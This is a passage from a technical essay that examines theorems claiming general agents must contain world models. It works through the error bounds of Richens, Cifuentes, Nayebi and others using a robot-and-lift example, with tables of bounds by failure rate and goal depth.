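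A simulation by Richens and Everitt gives some idea of typical errors. It used 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, and allowed regret of up to 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions. Their method still found the right causal structure in about 90 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the agent was simulated, not a trained network. It chose at random when both decisions met the regret limit, and otherwise made the best decision. A network that always errs in the same direction could mislead the method more often.

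The theorem's other conditions are demanding too. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility, which suits a program that labels photographs but not a robot that moves around. The agent must also cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and the observer must know the policy exactly in each case. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments would be enough if each revealed only one action sampled from the policy.

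### Agents that pursue goals in several steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaced the variety of interventions with a variety of goals and allowed the agent's actions to change its environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current one in full. Each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another, every state can be reached from every other, and there are at least two actions. The agent chooses each action deterministically, based on the goal and the history so far. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices.

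A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take an action in it, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of such sub-goals that the agent must complete in order, and the number of sub-goals is its depth n. If a goal offers alternative sequences, its depth is that of the longest one. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or alert an engineer. The repair takes many steps, each of which may fail, while finding the engineer is a single sub-goal. To do well, the robot has to judge which alternative is more likely to succeed.

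A bounded agent, in their definition, has a failure rate of at most δ for every goal ψ of depth n or less:

Pr(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × max Pr(ψ)

The maximum is over all possible policies, so δ measures regret relative to the best policy. At δ = 0.9, an agent needs to succeed only a tenth as often as that policy. The definition does not restrict how the agent is built or trained.

### How a choice reveals a probability

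A robot in a lobby can press a button that brings a lift with probability P. To find P, an observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. The robot must turn left or right and then press the button N times. If it turns left, the lift must come at most k times, and if it turns right, more than k times. Goals like this are diagnostic goals, because the robot's choice contains information about P. Each try has two sub-goals, pressing the button in the lobby and getting the required result, so with the opening turn the goal depth is n = 2N + 1.

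The robot cannot affect how often the lift comes, and it can always return to the lobby. The number of successes X therefore has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The best chance of success is Pr(X ≤ k) after a left turn and Pr(X > k) after a right turn. The robot's first turn commits it to one alternative, so the observer needs to see only that turn.

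The observer repeats the question for every k from 0 to N. If the lift comes about half the time, turning right is far better at k = 0 and turning left is certain to be better at k = N. A perfect robot switches at the median of X, which is always within one of the average, NP. The observer estimates P as k\*/N, where k\* is the lowest k at which the robot turns left. For N = 25 and P = 0.5, a perfect robot switches at 12 or 13, so the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52.

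An imperfect robot may turn the wrong way, but only when the two chances are close enough. Its overall chance of success cannot exceed the best chance on the side it has chosen. So it may turn left only if Pr(X ≤ k) is at least (1 − δ) times Pr(X > k), and the reverse holds for turning right. Applying these conditions to the left turn at k\* and the right turn just before it gives

Pr(X ≤ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)  and  Pr(X ≥ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

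The right-hand side is 0.5 when δ is 0, so k\* is then the median. It falls to 0.47 at δ = 0.1 and to 0.09 at δ = 0.9. Even a robot with a 90 per cent failure rate must therefore switch somewhere in roughly the middle 82 per cent of the distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then implies that k\* is within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of NP. Dividing by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's error bound for the estimate P̂:

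|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state yields a complete world model. Conant and Ashby's definition of a model was loose enough to include a heater on a fixed setting, but a fixed answer would not work here, because a robot that always turned left would almost certainly fail at k = 0 if the lift came regularly.

### How informative the bound is

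At P = 0.5, a failure rate δ of 0.1 and a depth of 51, which allows 25 tries, the error is at most about 0.105. Raising δ to 0.9 increases this bound only to 0.32. The bound is proportional to 1/√(1 − δ), which is 1.05 at δ = 0.1, 1.4 at 0.5 and 3.2 at 0.9. Depth matters more in practice, because halving the bound takes four times the depth.

An observer does not know P in advance, so the guaranteed accuracy is the formula's largest value, which occurs at P = 0.5. The bound is uninformative once this value reaches 0.5, which happens when (n − 1)(1 − δ) is 2 or less. At a depth of 51, the bound is uninformative for failure rates of 0.96 or more, and at a depth of 11, for rates of 0.8 or more. At a depth of 3, which allows a single try, it is uninformative even for a perfect agent.

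The table gives the bound at P = 0.5 for three depths. The last column gives the largest error allowed at a depth of 51, calculated directly from the binomial distribution instead of with Chebyshev's inequality.

| Failure rate δ | Bound, depth 11 | Bound, depth 51 | Bound, depth 501 | Largest possible error, depth 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.105 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
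| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | empty | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | empty | empty | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The published bound is very loose because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution, including ones much more spread out than the binomial. At a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.99, the bound gives no information, but the robot can cause an error of at most 0.22 in the observer's estimate.

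The difference is largest for good agents. To guarantee an error of 0.01 at δ = 0.1, the formula requires a depth of about 5,600, far more sub-goals than anyone would ordinarily give a robot. Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper estimate for small δ and large n, in which the error is the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and one proportional to 1/n. A direct calculation with the binomial distribution confirms that the required depth is much lower. At δ = 0.1, about 100 tries are enough for an error below 0.01 whatever the value of P, which corresponds to a depth of 201, still a long task but not an absurd one.

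### Rare events

The bound shrinks as P approaches 0, but more slowly than P does. If the lift comes 1 per cent of the time, the bound on the error at δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51 is 0.021, about twice P. At this P, and at any P up to about 0.029, the robot could answer all 26 diagnostic goals exactly as it would if the lift never came. Guaranteeing an error of no more than half of P requires a depth of about 880 when P is 0.01, and about 9 million when P is one in a million.

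Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or a non-zero failure rate need only learn a sparse world model, which covers common transitions and may leave out rare ones. Leaving them out is a serious problem when a rare outcome is very harmful, such as lift doors opening on an empty shaft.

But an upper limit on the error does not prove that an agent can do without the knowledge. Other goals of the same depth, which the proof does not use, could test for it. Suppose the robot must choose between getting the lift in a single try, with probability 0.01, and getting seven heads in a row from a fair coin, with probability 0.0078. Because the failure rate is relative, a robot with δ = 0.1 has to choose the lift, although both chances are tiny. If the lift's probability were 0.001, the robot would have to choose the coin. So an agent that met the definition for every goal of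 depth 51 would have to distinguish a lift probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001, at least in an environment that contained something like a fair coin.

Impossible events are an exception, because when P is exactly 0 the bound is also 0 for any failure rate below 1. Turning right can then never succeed, so the robot must turn left from the start, and the estimate is correct. But the observer cannot conclude that an event is impossible from an estimate of 0, because the estimate may also be 0 for events that are rare but possible.

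### When failures accumulate with depth

For any fixed δ below 1, the error approaches zero as the depth increases. Richens and colleagues take this to mean that an agent that achieves long-horizon goals, even with a high failure rate, must have learned a highly accurate world model. Levine notes that the error is of order 1/√n even for agents that usually fail.

However, a real agent's failure rate usually depends on depth. A robot might always pick the better alternative but have a 1 per cent chance of ruining the task at each sub-goal, by getting stuck or losing count. Its failure rate would be 40 per cent at a depth of 51, 87 per cent at 201 and over 99 per cent at 501. At first, the benefit of added depth outweighs the added failures, and the bound at P = 0.5 falls to a minimum of about 0.12 at a depth of around 100. It then rises to 0.39 at a depth of 501, and well before 1,000 it no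 longer limits the error at all.

Replacing Chebyshev's inequality with the binomial distribution would stop the bound from rising, but the bound would still level off at about 0.10, so no depth guarantees an error much below 0.1 for this robot. To bring the published bound down to 0.01, the robot could slip on at most about one in every 13,600 sub-goals. The theorem gives tight guarantees only for agents that are extremely reliable over long tasks, a much stronger requirement than a failure rate below 1.

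The robot's choices may still reveal P very accurately, since it never picks the wrong alternative. But the observer can't be sure of that from the failure rate, which could be the same for a clumsy robot and a misinformed one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. If an agent has learned a good world model but violates their definition, for instance because it plans badly, their method is not guaranteed to recover that model.

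### One goal that always fails

The theorem's failure rate, δ, is a worst case, so if the agent always fails at even one diagnostic goal, δ is 1. The formula then divides by zero and gives no error bound at any depth.

Suppose the lift comes half the time and the robot chooses perfectly on 25 of the 26 diagnostic goals. At k = 0, it turns left, committing to 25 tries in which the lift never comes. Its chance of success is about one in 34 million. The observer looks for the lowest k at which the robot turns left, which is 0, and so estimates P as 0. The error is 0.5, although the robot chose wrongly on under 4 per cent of the goals. A single mistake can therefore ruin this method of estimation, so the bound is uninformative not only because the proof is cautious. The other 25 answers still point to a probability near 0.5, which an observer who considered all the answers would notice.

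The result needs a somewhat weaker assumption than the theorem states. The theorem assumes a limited failure rate on every goal up to depth n, but Richens and colleagues note that the proof uses only about n of these goals for each transition. Failure at an unrelated task therefore does not affect the result, and failure on a diagnostic goal for one transition does not affect the estimates for the others. An environment with ten states and four actions has 400 combinations of state, action and next state, and so 10,400 diagnostic goals at a depth of 51. If the agent always failed at one in 1,000 of these goals, scattered at random, about ten of the 400 estimates would lose their guarantee.

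Trained networks rarely fail at random, though. A network that could not count beyond ten might choose the "more than k" option in every diagnostic goal with k above ten, whichever transition the goal was about. At k = 25 it would need more than 25 successes in 25 tries, which is impossible. Its worst-case failure rate would be 100 per cent for every transition, and the guarantee would no longer cover any of the world model.

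Checking that an agent satisfies the assumption is also hard. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy, and calculating that policy's chance of success on a diagnostic goal requires knowing P. This can be partly avoided because no policy can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. A robot that succeeds in at least 45 per cent of attempts at every diagnostic goal must therefore have a failure rate of at most 0.55, whatever P is, and at a depth of 51 this limits the error to 0.15. But the observer would have to measure the success rate on every goal separately, and could use the same attempts to estimate P directly by counting how often the lift came.

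Every agent that Richens and colleagues trained in their experiment failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. In this respect, the objection that real agents do not meet the premises is correct, even for a theorem meant to allow for imperfection. The theorem requires a minimum level of performance instead of perfection, but it allows no exceptions, and for a trained network that may be the harder condition to meet. A limit on average regret would be easier to meet for a robot that makes one absurd choice in 26.

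## Error bounds for average performance and for random choices

The worst-case bound guarantees nothing about a robot that handles 25 of 26 diagnostic goals perfectly and one very badly. The bound also assumes that the robot always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. Many trained networks don't. PPO, a standard method for training a network by reward, produces a network that gives each action a probability and then samples one. Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions, and both allow random choices. Cifuentes still assumes a limit on worst-case regret, while Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes a limit only on average regret. Both proofs depend on the same inequality, which relates regret on an either-or task to the probability of choosing the worse side.

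### How regret limits the wrong bet

A diagnostic goal is a bet on whether the lift will come at most k times in N tries (a left turn) or more than k (a right turn). Exactly one of these will happen, so the two chances add up to 1. Call them ½ + γ and ½ − γ, where γ is the margin, and suppose the robot takes the worse side with probability w. Its chance of success is then at most

(1 − w)(½ + γ) + w(½ − γ) = ½ + γ − 2γw.

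The best policy succeeds with probability ½ + γ. The relative regret δ is therefore at least 2γw/(½ + γ), which rearranges to

w ≤ δ/c(γ),  where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

At a margin of 0.25, the chances are 75 and 25 per cent and c is 2/3. A robot that makes the wrong bet 30 per cent of the time wins 60 per cent of the time instead of 75, so its regret is 20 per cent. At a margin of 0.05, the chances are 55 and 45 per cent, and even a robot that is always wrong has a regret of 18 per cent. A regret limit of 20 per cent therefore allows any behaviour on the closer bet. Low regret shows that a robot gets the clear bets right, but shows little about the close ones. Because c grows with the margin, the limit on w at one margin also holds for every clearer bet.

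### Policies that choose at random

Cifuentes assumes a failure rate of at most δ, with δ below 0.5, on every goal up to depth n = 2N + 1. The observer finds the largest k at which the robot is at least as likely to turn right as left, and divides it by N. The error in this estimate is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N,  where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

The formula comes from the condition under which the robot must favour the better side, meaning that w is below ½. The inequality for w guarantees this once the margin exceeds δ/(2(1 − δ)). At δ = 0.2, the robot must favour any side with a chance above 62.5 per cent. At δ = 0.49, it need only favour sides with a chance above 98 per cent, so its preference may switch almost anywhere between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the number of successes. That range is only moderately wide, because extreme numbers of successes are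 very rare in a binomial distribution. L grows from 0.98 at δ = 0.2 to 3.9 at δ = 0.49, which doubles the main term of the bound.

In an example from Cifuentes, P is 0.35, the robot gets 20 tries and δ is 0.2. The robot must favour turning right for every k up to 5 and turning left for every k of 8 or more. It may favour either when k is 6 or 7, so the observer's estimate is 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. The error is at most 0.10, while the formula's bound is 0.23.

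The table gives the formula's value at P = 0.5, with the earlier bound for deterministic policies for comparison.

| Failure rate δ | L | Random choices, depth 51 | Random choices, depth 2,001 | Deterministic choices, depth 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.49 | 3.9 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.499 | 6.2 | empty | 0.06 | 0.14 |
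| 0.5 | none | no bound | no bound | 0.14 |

At a depth of 2,001, the guarantee is still good at δ = 0.499 but disappears at 0.5, because a robot can toss a coin to decide which way to turn. Its chance of success is then half of Pr(X ≤ k) plus half of Pr(X > k), which is always 0.5. No policy can succeed with probability above 1, so the coin-tossing robot has a failure rate of at most 0.5 on every diagnostic goal, at every depth and in every environment, even though its choices contain no information about the lift. A deterministic robot has to choose one side, and at extreme values of k the wrong side has almost no chance of success, so the deterministic bound still holds at failure rates of 0.9.

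A simpler argument also gives the threshold of 0.5. Suppose the observer records only the turn that the robot is more likely to make. If that turn is the worse one, then w is at least ½, and the relative shortfall from always making it is at most 2δ. The recorded turns are therefore those of a deterministic robot with a failure rate of at most 2δ, and the deterministic theorem applies to them when 2δ is below 1. At a depth of 51, this argument gives a tighter bound than Cifuentes's formula up to a δ of about 0.45. At δ = 0.2, for example, the bound is 0.13 instead of 0.21. Randomness therefore loosens the bound less at low failure rates than the table implies.

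The threshold matters more for agents whose failures accumulate. The robot that ruins the task at 1 per cent of sub-goals fails more than 50 per cent of the time once goals reach a depth of 69. If an observer can't rule out that it chooses at random, goals longer than this provide no guarantee. The lowest error bound for this robot is about 0.28 from Cifuentes's formula and 0.19 from the argument from doubled failure rates, compared with 0.12 from the deterministic bound.

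Cifuentes notes that the threshold comes from using goals with two alternatives. If a goal had four alternatives, such as four ranges for the number of successes, a robot that guessed would succeed only a quarter of the time. When one range was almost certain, its failure rate would be about 0.75. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 on every goal of that depth, including these, would therefore have to do more than guess. Nobody has yet turned this into an error bound, so the theorem does not cover a network that samples its actions and fails half the time, though such a network may well have a world model.

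### A limit on average regret

Random choices are a smaller problem for trained networks than uneven competence. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no realistic agent meets a worst-case limit on its failure rate, and proves this for one class of policies. For any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal will exceed that rate on some goal. This result is limited because such a policy keeps no record of which sub-goals it has completed, so it must fail any goal that requires one action on the first visit to a room and a different action on the next. The proof doesn't cover agents that remember their history, but they can still fail completely at something, as the robot with one absurd choice shows.

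Nayebi assumes only that regret is at most δ̄ on average over all diagnostic goals, meaning every combination of state, action, next state and threshold k. Since one wrong answer can ruin an estimate based on where the robot first switches, Nayebi's estimate uses all the answers. If r_k is the probability that the robot turns right at threshold k, the estimate is

P̂ = (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_N − ½)/N,

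cut off at 0 and 1. A perfect robot turns right at every k below the median number of successes and left from there on, so the sum of its r_k is the median. Each wrong bet changes the sum by at most its probability, w.

The proof then divides the bets into close ones, with margins below some chosen γ, and clear ones. It assumes the worst about the close bets, that the robot gets all of them wrong. Chebyshev's inequality limits their number to 2t√(NP(1 − P)) + 2, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). For the clear bets, the probabilities of being wrong add up to at most the total regret divided by c(γ). Putting these together and dividing by N gives, for a single transition,

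|P̂ − P| ≤ 2t√(P(1 − P)/N) + ((N + 1)/N) × (average regret)/c(γ) + 3.5/N.

Averaging over all transitions gives the theorem. Because √(P(1 − P)) is never more than ½, the theorem also has a simpler form:

average error ≤ t/√N + δ̄/c(γ) + O(1/N).

The last term stands for quantities that shrink in proportion to 1/N, mainly the 3.5/N.

This method gives a sensible estimate for the robot that turns the wrong way only at k = 0. Its lift comes half the time, and in 25 tries a perfect robot would turn right at 12 thresholds. This one turns right at 11, so the estimate is 10.5/25, or 0.42, where the earlier method gave 0. The guarantee is much weaker. The robot's average regret on these 26 goals is 0.038, but even with the best choice of γ, the single-transition bound is 0.50, no better than a blind guess. Most of that 0.50 comes from looseness in the proof, which Nayebi acknowledges can occur for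 small N. A direct calculation with the binomial distribution shows that no robot with this average regret could produce an estimate more than 0.11 from the true value.

An average is also easier to check than a worst case. Regret on a goal is never greater than the chance of failing it, so an observer can bound the average regret by testing a random sample of diagnostic goals instead of every one. If the robot succeeds at 99 per cent of the sample, its average regret is at most 1 per cent, subject to sampling error.

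### Why greater depth stops helping

Take γ = 0.25, 100 tries (a depth of 201) and an average regret of 0.05. Then t is 1.73 and c is 0.67, and the simpler form gives

1.73/10 + 0.05/0.67 = 0.173 + 0.075 = 0.248.

The remaining terms raise this to 0.28. The observer can choose γ, but the best choice, about 0.19, lowers the 0.248 only to 0.24.

More tries shrink the first part of the bound but not the second, which is 0.075, so even with 10,000 tries the bound is about 0.085. A larger γ brings the second part down towards 0.05, but never below it, because c approaches 1 as γ approaches ½. The bound therefore stays above δ̄ however deep the goals are.

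A better proof could not remove this floor. Suppose a tenth of all transitions have a probability of 0.5, and the robot turns left on every goal about them but handles all other goals perfectly. When N is large, it almost certainly fails about half the goals in that tenth, so its average regret is close to 0.05. Its estimates for that tenth are all 0 instead of 0.5, so the average error is also 0.05 at any depth.

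A worst-case limit excludes this robot. If the lift comes half the time, a bet on at most 10 successes in 100 tries almost always fails, so any worst-case limit on the failure rate below 1 rules out such bets once N is large enough. An average limit allows the robot to be completely wrong about some transitions if it is right about enough others.

A limit on average regret, however, has no threshold like the one at 0.5. A robot that tosses a coin for every bet has an average regret close to 0.5 on long goals, and the bound for it is uninformative, as it should be. Below that level, the floor falls in proportion as regret rises, a gradual decline that the worst-case theorem for random policies does not offer.

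### A robot that always bets on few successes

With 20 states, the bound of 0.248 on the average error is uninformative, because an observer who ignores the robot and estimates every transition probability as 0 has an average error of only 0.05. The probabilities of all the next states after a given action add up to 1, so with |S| states their average is exactly 1/|S|, which is also this observer's average error. The bound is about five times larger. An average error of 0.25 would be informative if the alternative were a blind guess of 0.5, but most transition probabilities in an environment with many states are small.

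The robot in the last example, which was wrong about a tenth of all transitions, may know nothing. Suppose there are 20 states and each action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Then a tenth of the transitions have a probability of 0.5 and the rest are impossible. Turning left is always correct for the impossible transitions, so a robot that turns left whatever the goal is will be wrong about at most a tenth of all transitions.

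This policy does well in any environment with many states. Its chance of failing at threshold k is Pr(X > k). The sum of these chances over all k is the expected number of successes, NP, so the policy's average regret on the goals for one transition is below P. Its average regret over all transitions is below 1/|S|. With 20 states, the robot wins more than 95 per cent of its bets without responding to anything, like the heater on a fixed setting, and it satisfies Nayebi's assumption with δ̄ = 0.05.

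Since the bound never falls below δ̄, it can be informative only if the average regret is below 1/|S|. This threshold is 5 per cent for 20 states and 0.16 per cent for a maze with 625 squares. An average regret of 1 per cent may therefore be strong evidence of a world model in a small environment but no evidence of one in a large environment.

The sharper form of the theorem gives a smaller bound because it keeps the average of √(P(1 − P)) instead of replacing it with ½. If each action leads to one of two states out of 20 with equal probability, that average is 0.05. With γ = 0.25, 100 tries and an average regret of 0.05, the first part falls from 0.173 to 0.017, but the regret term is still 0.075. The total is 0.09 before the last terms and 0.13 with them, both worse than guessing 0. If every action could lead to any of the 20 states with equal probability, the total would be 0.15 before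 the last terms. At this regret, the sharper bound is worse than guessing 0 in every environment with 20 states.

The bound becomes informative at lower regret. With an average regret of 0.01 and 1,000 tries, the full bound in the environment with two possible next states is 0.024, about half the error of guessing 0. The simpler form is about 0.07, which is still uninformative. The theorem can therefore give an informative bound for an imperfect agent in a small environment, but only if the agent makes few mistakes on goals about 2,000 sub-goals deep.

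Much of the difficulty comes from averaging over impossible transitions, and an observer who knows roughly which transitions are possible can leave the others out. The inequality for a single transition holds before any averaging, so the average can cover any chosen set. Suppose the set contains only transitions with a probability of 0.5. With an average regret of 0.05 on their goals and 100 tries, the bound on the average error is 0.28, below the error of 0.5 from guessing 0 every time. A robot that always turned left would have an average regret of about 0.47 on this set, well above the 0.05 limit. Nayebi adds a similar safeguard to later theorems about hidden states, but not to the theorem about transition probabilities. The safeguard requires each of the two answers to be clearly correct a minimum share of the time.

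### Guarantees for particular transitions

A low average error still allows large errors in individual transition probabilities. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so with an average error of 0.01, 40 of them could be wrong by 0.5. One of those could be the probability that lift doors open on an empty shaft. An observer who cares about that event needs the agent to have low regret on the goals that test it, however well it performs on average on other goals.

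Lu and colleagues take this approach. For each transition, they ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes in N tries and exactly r + 1, for every r from 0 to N − 1. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, with δ below 0.5, the error for that transition is at most

1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + P(1 − P) × δ/(1 − 2δ).

At P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 tries, this bound is 0.055, about half the worst-case bound at the same depth. The bound stays the same even if the agent fails completely at goals about other transitions.

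This bound also has a floor, even though it assumes a worst-case limit. Two neighbouring numbers of successes have similar chances, and a failure rate of δ lets the agent choose the less likely one whenever its chance is at least (1 − δ) times the other's. The largest shift this can cause in the estimate hardly depends on the number of tries. At δ = 0.1, the error bound levels off at 0.031, and from δ = 0.4 it is uninformative at any depth. Questions about "at most k" and "more than k" successes avoid this problem because, over many tries, one of the two is almost certain unless k is very close to the average.

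The procedure also needs the true transition probability, or a good independent estimate of it, to decide whether a transition passes. An engineer with a simulator can therefore use it to find out which parts of the environment an agent understands, but it cannot be used to learn about the environment from the agent. Lu and colleagues leave random policies to future work, though Nayebi's inequality for a single transition already covers them. That inequality requires many more tries but holds even if the agent samples its actions and occasionally gives an absurd answer, including about the transition in question.

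## How broad the tasks must be

Every error bound so far assumes that the agent is competent across a family of goals. Part of the objection was that trained networks face far fewer tasks than the theorems require. Some of the theorems are stated for families larger than any network could ever face, but their proofs use only a tiny part of those families.

### How many goals the proofs use

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes competence on every goal up to depth n. An environment with two states and two actions has four state-action pairs, which form 16 sets. A simple goal combines one of these sets with one of three times (now, next or eventually), so there are 48 simple goals. At depth 2, there are 2,304 sequences of simple goals. A goal can include any selection of these sequences as alternatives, so there are 2^2,304 goals, or about 10^693. At depth 3, there are more than 10^33,000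 goals.

Cifuentes points out that this growth is doubly exponential. The number of sequences grows exponentially with depth, and the number of goals grows exponentially with the number of sequences. Many of the descriptions are equivalent, but removing duplicates still leaves doubly exponential growth.

The proof needs only the diagnostic goals, of which there are (N + 1)|A||S|². Nayebi also gives a count of this order, which grows only in proportion to depth. For 20 states, five actions and 50 tries (a depth of 101), there are 51 × 2,000, or 102,000, goals. Richens and colleagues note that an observer can ask fewer questions by using a binary search over the thresholds. Six questions are then enough to find a place where the robot changes its turn, so the whole environment takes about 12,000 questions.

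If an agent is competent on this small set of tasks, a planner could use the probabilities recovered from it to pursue any goal in the environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that this is how training on a limited range of tasks could prepare a network for many others. The theorem shows only that the necessary information is present, not that the network can use it on a new task.

When the set of goals is small, a lookup table could also pass every diagnostic goal. It would need only the 102,000 answers, each left or right, which take up about 13 kilobytes, and a list of routes back to each state. The observer would still recover the right probabilities from the table, because the answers contain them. A narrow family of tasks can therefore be enough to recover a world model but not to rule out a lookup table.

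### Goals with only two alternatives

The diagnostic goals are short in English but long in the theorem's formal language, which has no phrase for "at most 12 times". A goal must instead list every acceptable sequence of results, and the two sides of a bet on 25 tries together contain all 2²⁵ sequences, about 34 million. Cifuentes proves that much simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, are sufficient.

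In the lift example, the robot can turn left and then get the lift r times in a row, or turn right and then fail to get it s times in a row. The chances are P^r and (1 − P)^s. A perfect robot turns left only if P^r is at least as large as (1 − P)^s, which is the same as

r/s ≤ ln(1 − P)/ln P.

The right-hand side rises with P, from 0 at P = 0 to 1 at P = 0.5. The observer fixes s at N and raises r until the robot stops betting on successes, which determines the right-hand side to within 1/N. If P is above 0.5, the observer swaps successes and failures.

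Suppose P is 0.35 and N is 25. A perfect robot prefers 10 successes to 25 failures, but 25 failures to 11 successes. The observer can conclude that P lies between 0.346 and 0.361, so the midpoint is wrong by at most 0.008. At the depth used here, 51, the bound of Richens and colleagues allows a perfect agent an error of about 0.10.

The method is less precise for rare events. If P is below about 0.09, the robot prefers 25 failures even to a single success, and the observer can only estimate P as 0. This cut-off shrinks roughly as (ln N)/N, so the error in Cifuentes's theorem is of order (log n)/n. The bound in the proof, 2 ln(N + 1)/N, is loose for common events. At P = 0.5, it takes about 700 tries to fall below the earlier bound for a perfect agent.

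Imperfection increases the observer's maximum error only slightly, to about 0.015. Each extra success multiplies the chance of the run by P, which is 0.35 here, while a failure rate of 0.4 lets the robot choose a bet with as little as 60 per cent of the better bet's chance of winning. The robot could therefore stop betting on successes at ten instead of 11, but no earlier, and it could not continue betting on them at 11. Cifuentes proves the general result for deterministic policies with a failure rate below 0.5, using runs up to three times as long, and expects that a longer proof could remove the limit of 0.5.

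However, even the best policy almost never achieves these goals. The chance of ten successes in a row is about one in 36,000, and the chance of 25 failures in a row is about one in 48,000. The robot must still choose the better of the two, because the failure rate is measured relative to the best policy. But a network trained by reward would hardly ever receive any, and it would need millions of attempts at each alternative to learn which was better. In the original diagnostic goals, the better side always has a chance of at least one half. Cifuentes's goals are simpler to write down, but a network is unlikely to choose the better alternative unless it has learned P from something else.

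### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

A large number of goals does not make up for a lack of depth. Suppose an agent is perfect at every goal that it must achieve with its next action. In an environment with 20 states, about a million sets of states could be the target, far more than the 102,000 diagnostic goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who sees all of this agent's choices may still be unable to bound any transition probability.

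To be perfect at immediate goals, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead into each target set. Imagine a building where all the lobby buttons do the same thing, bringing the lift with probability P. Every button is optimal for every immediate goal, whatever P is, so the observer can't infer P from the robot's choices. The diagnostic goals would reveal P even in this building, because they require the robot to judge how often the lift will come in many tries.

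The theorem explains why the main bound gives no information at a depth of 1, and shows that a better proof could not fix this. But it applies only to bounds on individual probabilities. A short-sighted agent's choices can still reveal comparisons between probabilities, as the optimal policy did for the robot with two rooms and two buttons. A network trained on immediate goals may also learn the probabilities, even though the theorem shows that it can succeed without them.

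Besides giving an agent repeated tries, an observer can estimate probabilities from its choices by varying the odds it is offered. Nayebi considers bets on whether an event will happen, in environments with hidden states. Simple bets cannot generally reveal how likely the event is, because two environments can give it different probabilities but have the same best bet on every test. The observer learns more by making the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and varying those odds. With ten evenly spaced odds, the estimated probability has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 0.01. So even short tasks can require knowledge of probabilities if they compare an uncertain outcome with one of known probability.

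### Models of part of the environment

The estimate for each transition uses only the diagnostic goals about that transition, so an agent that is competent with only some actions should have a model of only those actions. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this that also allows occasional failures. They call a combination of state and action an affordance if the action reliably does what the agent intends in that state. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room.

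Three parameters describe the agent. One is the depth n of the tasks, and another is a limit ζ on its absolute regret. The third, written η here, is the probability that the agent exceeds that limit on a given task. For a deterministic agent, the error in each transition probability for an afforded action satisfies

Pr(|P̂ − P| ≥ φ + x) ≤ ρ^(Nx)/(1 − ρ),

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(N(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(η(1 − η)), for any x above 0 and η below 0.5. The first part of the error, φ, resembles the worst-case bound and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The extra error x comes from the occasional failures, and large values of x quickly become unlikely as the number of tries grows.

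The table gives the error that the formula guarantees with 95 per cent probability when ζ is 0.1.

| Chance of exceeding the regret limit (η) | Depth 51 | Depth 201 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | empty | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The method can tolerate an absurd answer because the observer looks at all the thresholds and chooses the switching point that contradicts the fewest answers. The robot's wrong turn at k = 0 alone would therefore have almost no effect on the estimate. If only ten of the 100 combinations of state and action are affordances, the observer needs 10,200 goals instead of 102,000 at a depth of 101.

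The weak point is the assumption that failures on different tasks are independent. The network that cannot count beyond ten fails on a block of neighbouring thresholds, so fitting a switching point to its answers would give the wrong result. A good average score over all tasks of depth n would not be enough either, because the diagnostic goals are such a tiny share of those tasks that an agent could fail every one of them and its average would barely change. The proof needs the limit on failures to hold for each diagnostic goal separately. It also assumes that all tasks share the same transition probabilities, so the tasks vary in their goals rather than their environment.

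A partial model can be more useful for planning than a complete one. Suppose only one sequence of five actions solves a task, and there are 100 actions to choose from at each step. Random search takes 10¹⁰ attempts on average. If a partial model narrows the choice to ten actions that include all those in the solution, the search takes 100,000 attempts on average. If the model leaves out a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues guard against this by occasionally trying actions outside the model, at a rate that adapts to the task. For sequences of five actions, this takes at most about 35 times as many attempts as the best fixed rate would.

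### Changes to the environment

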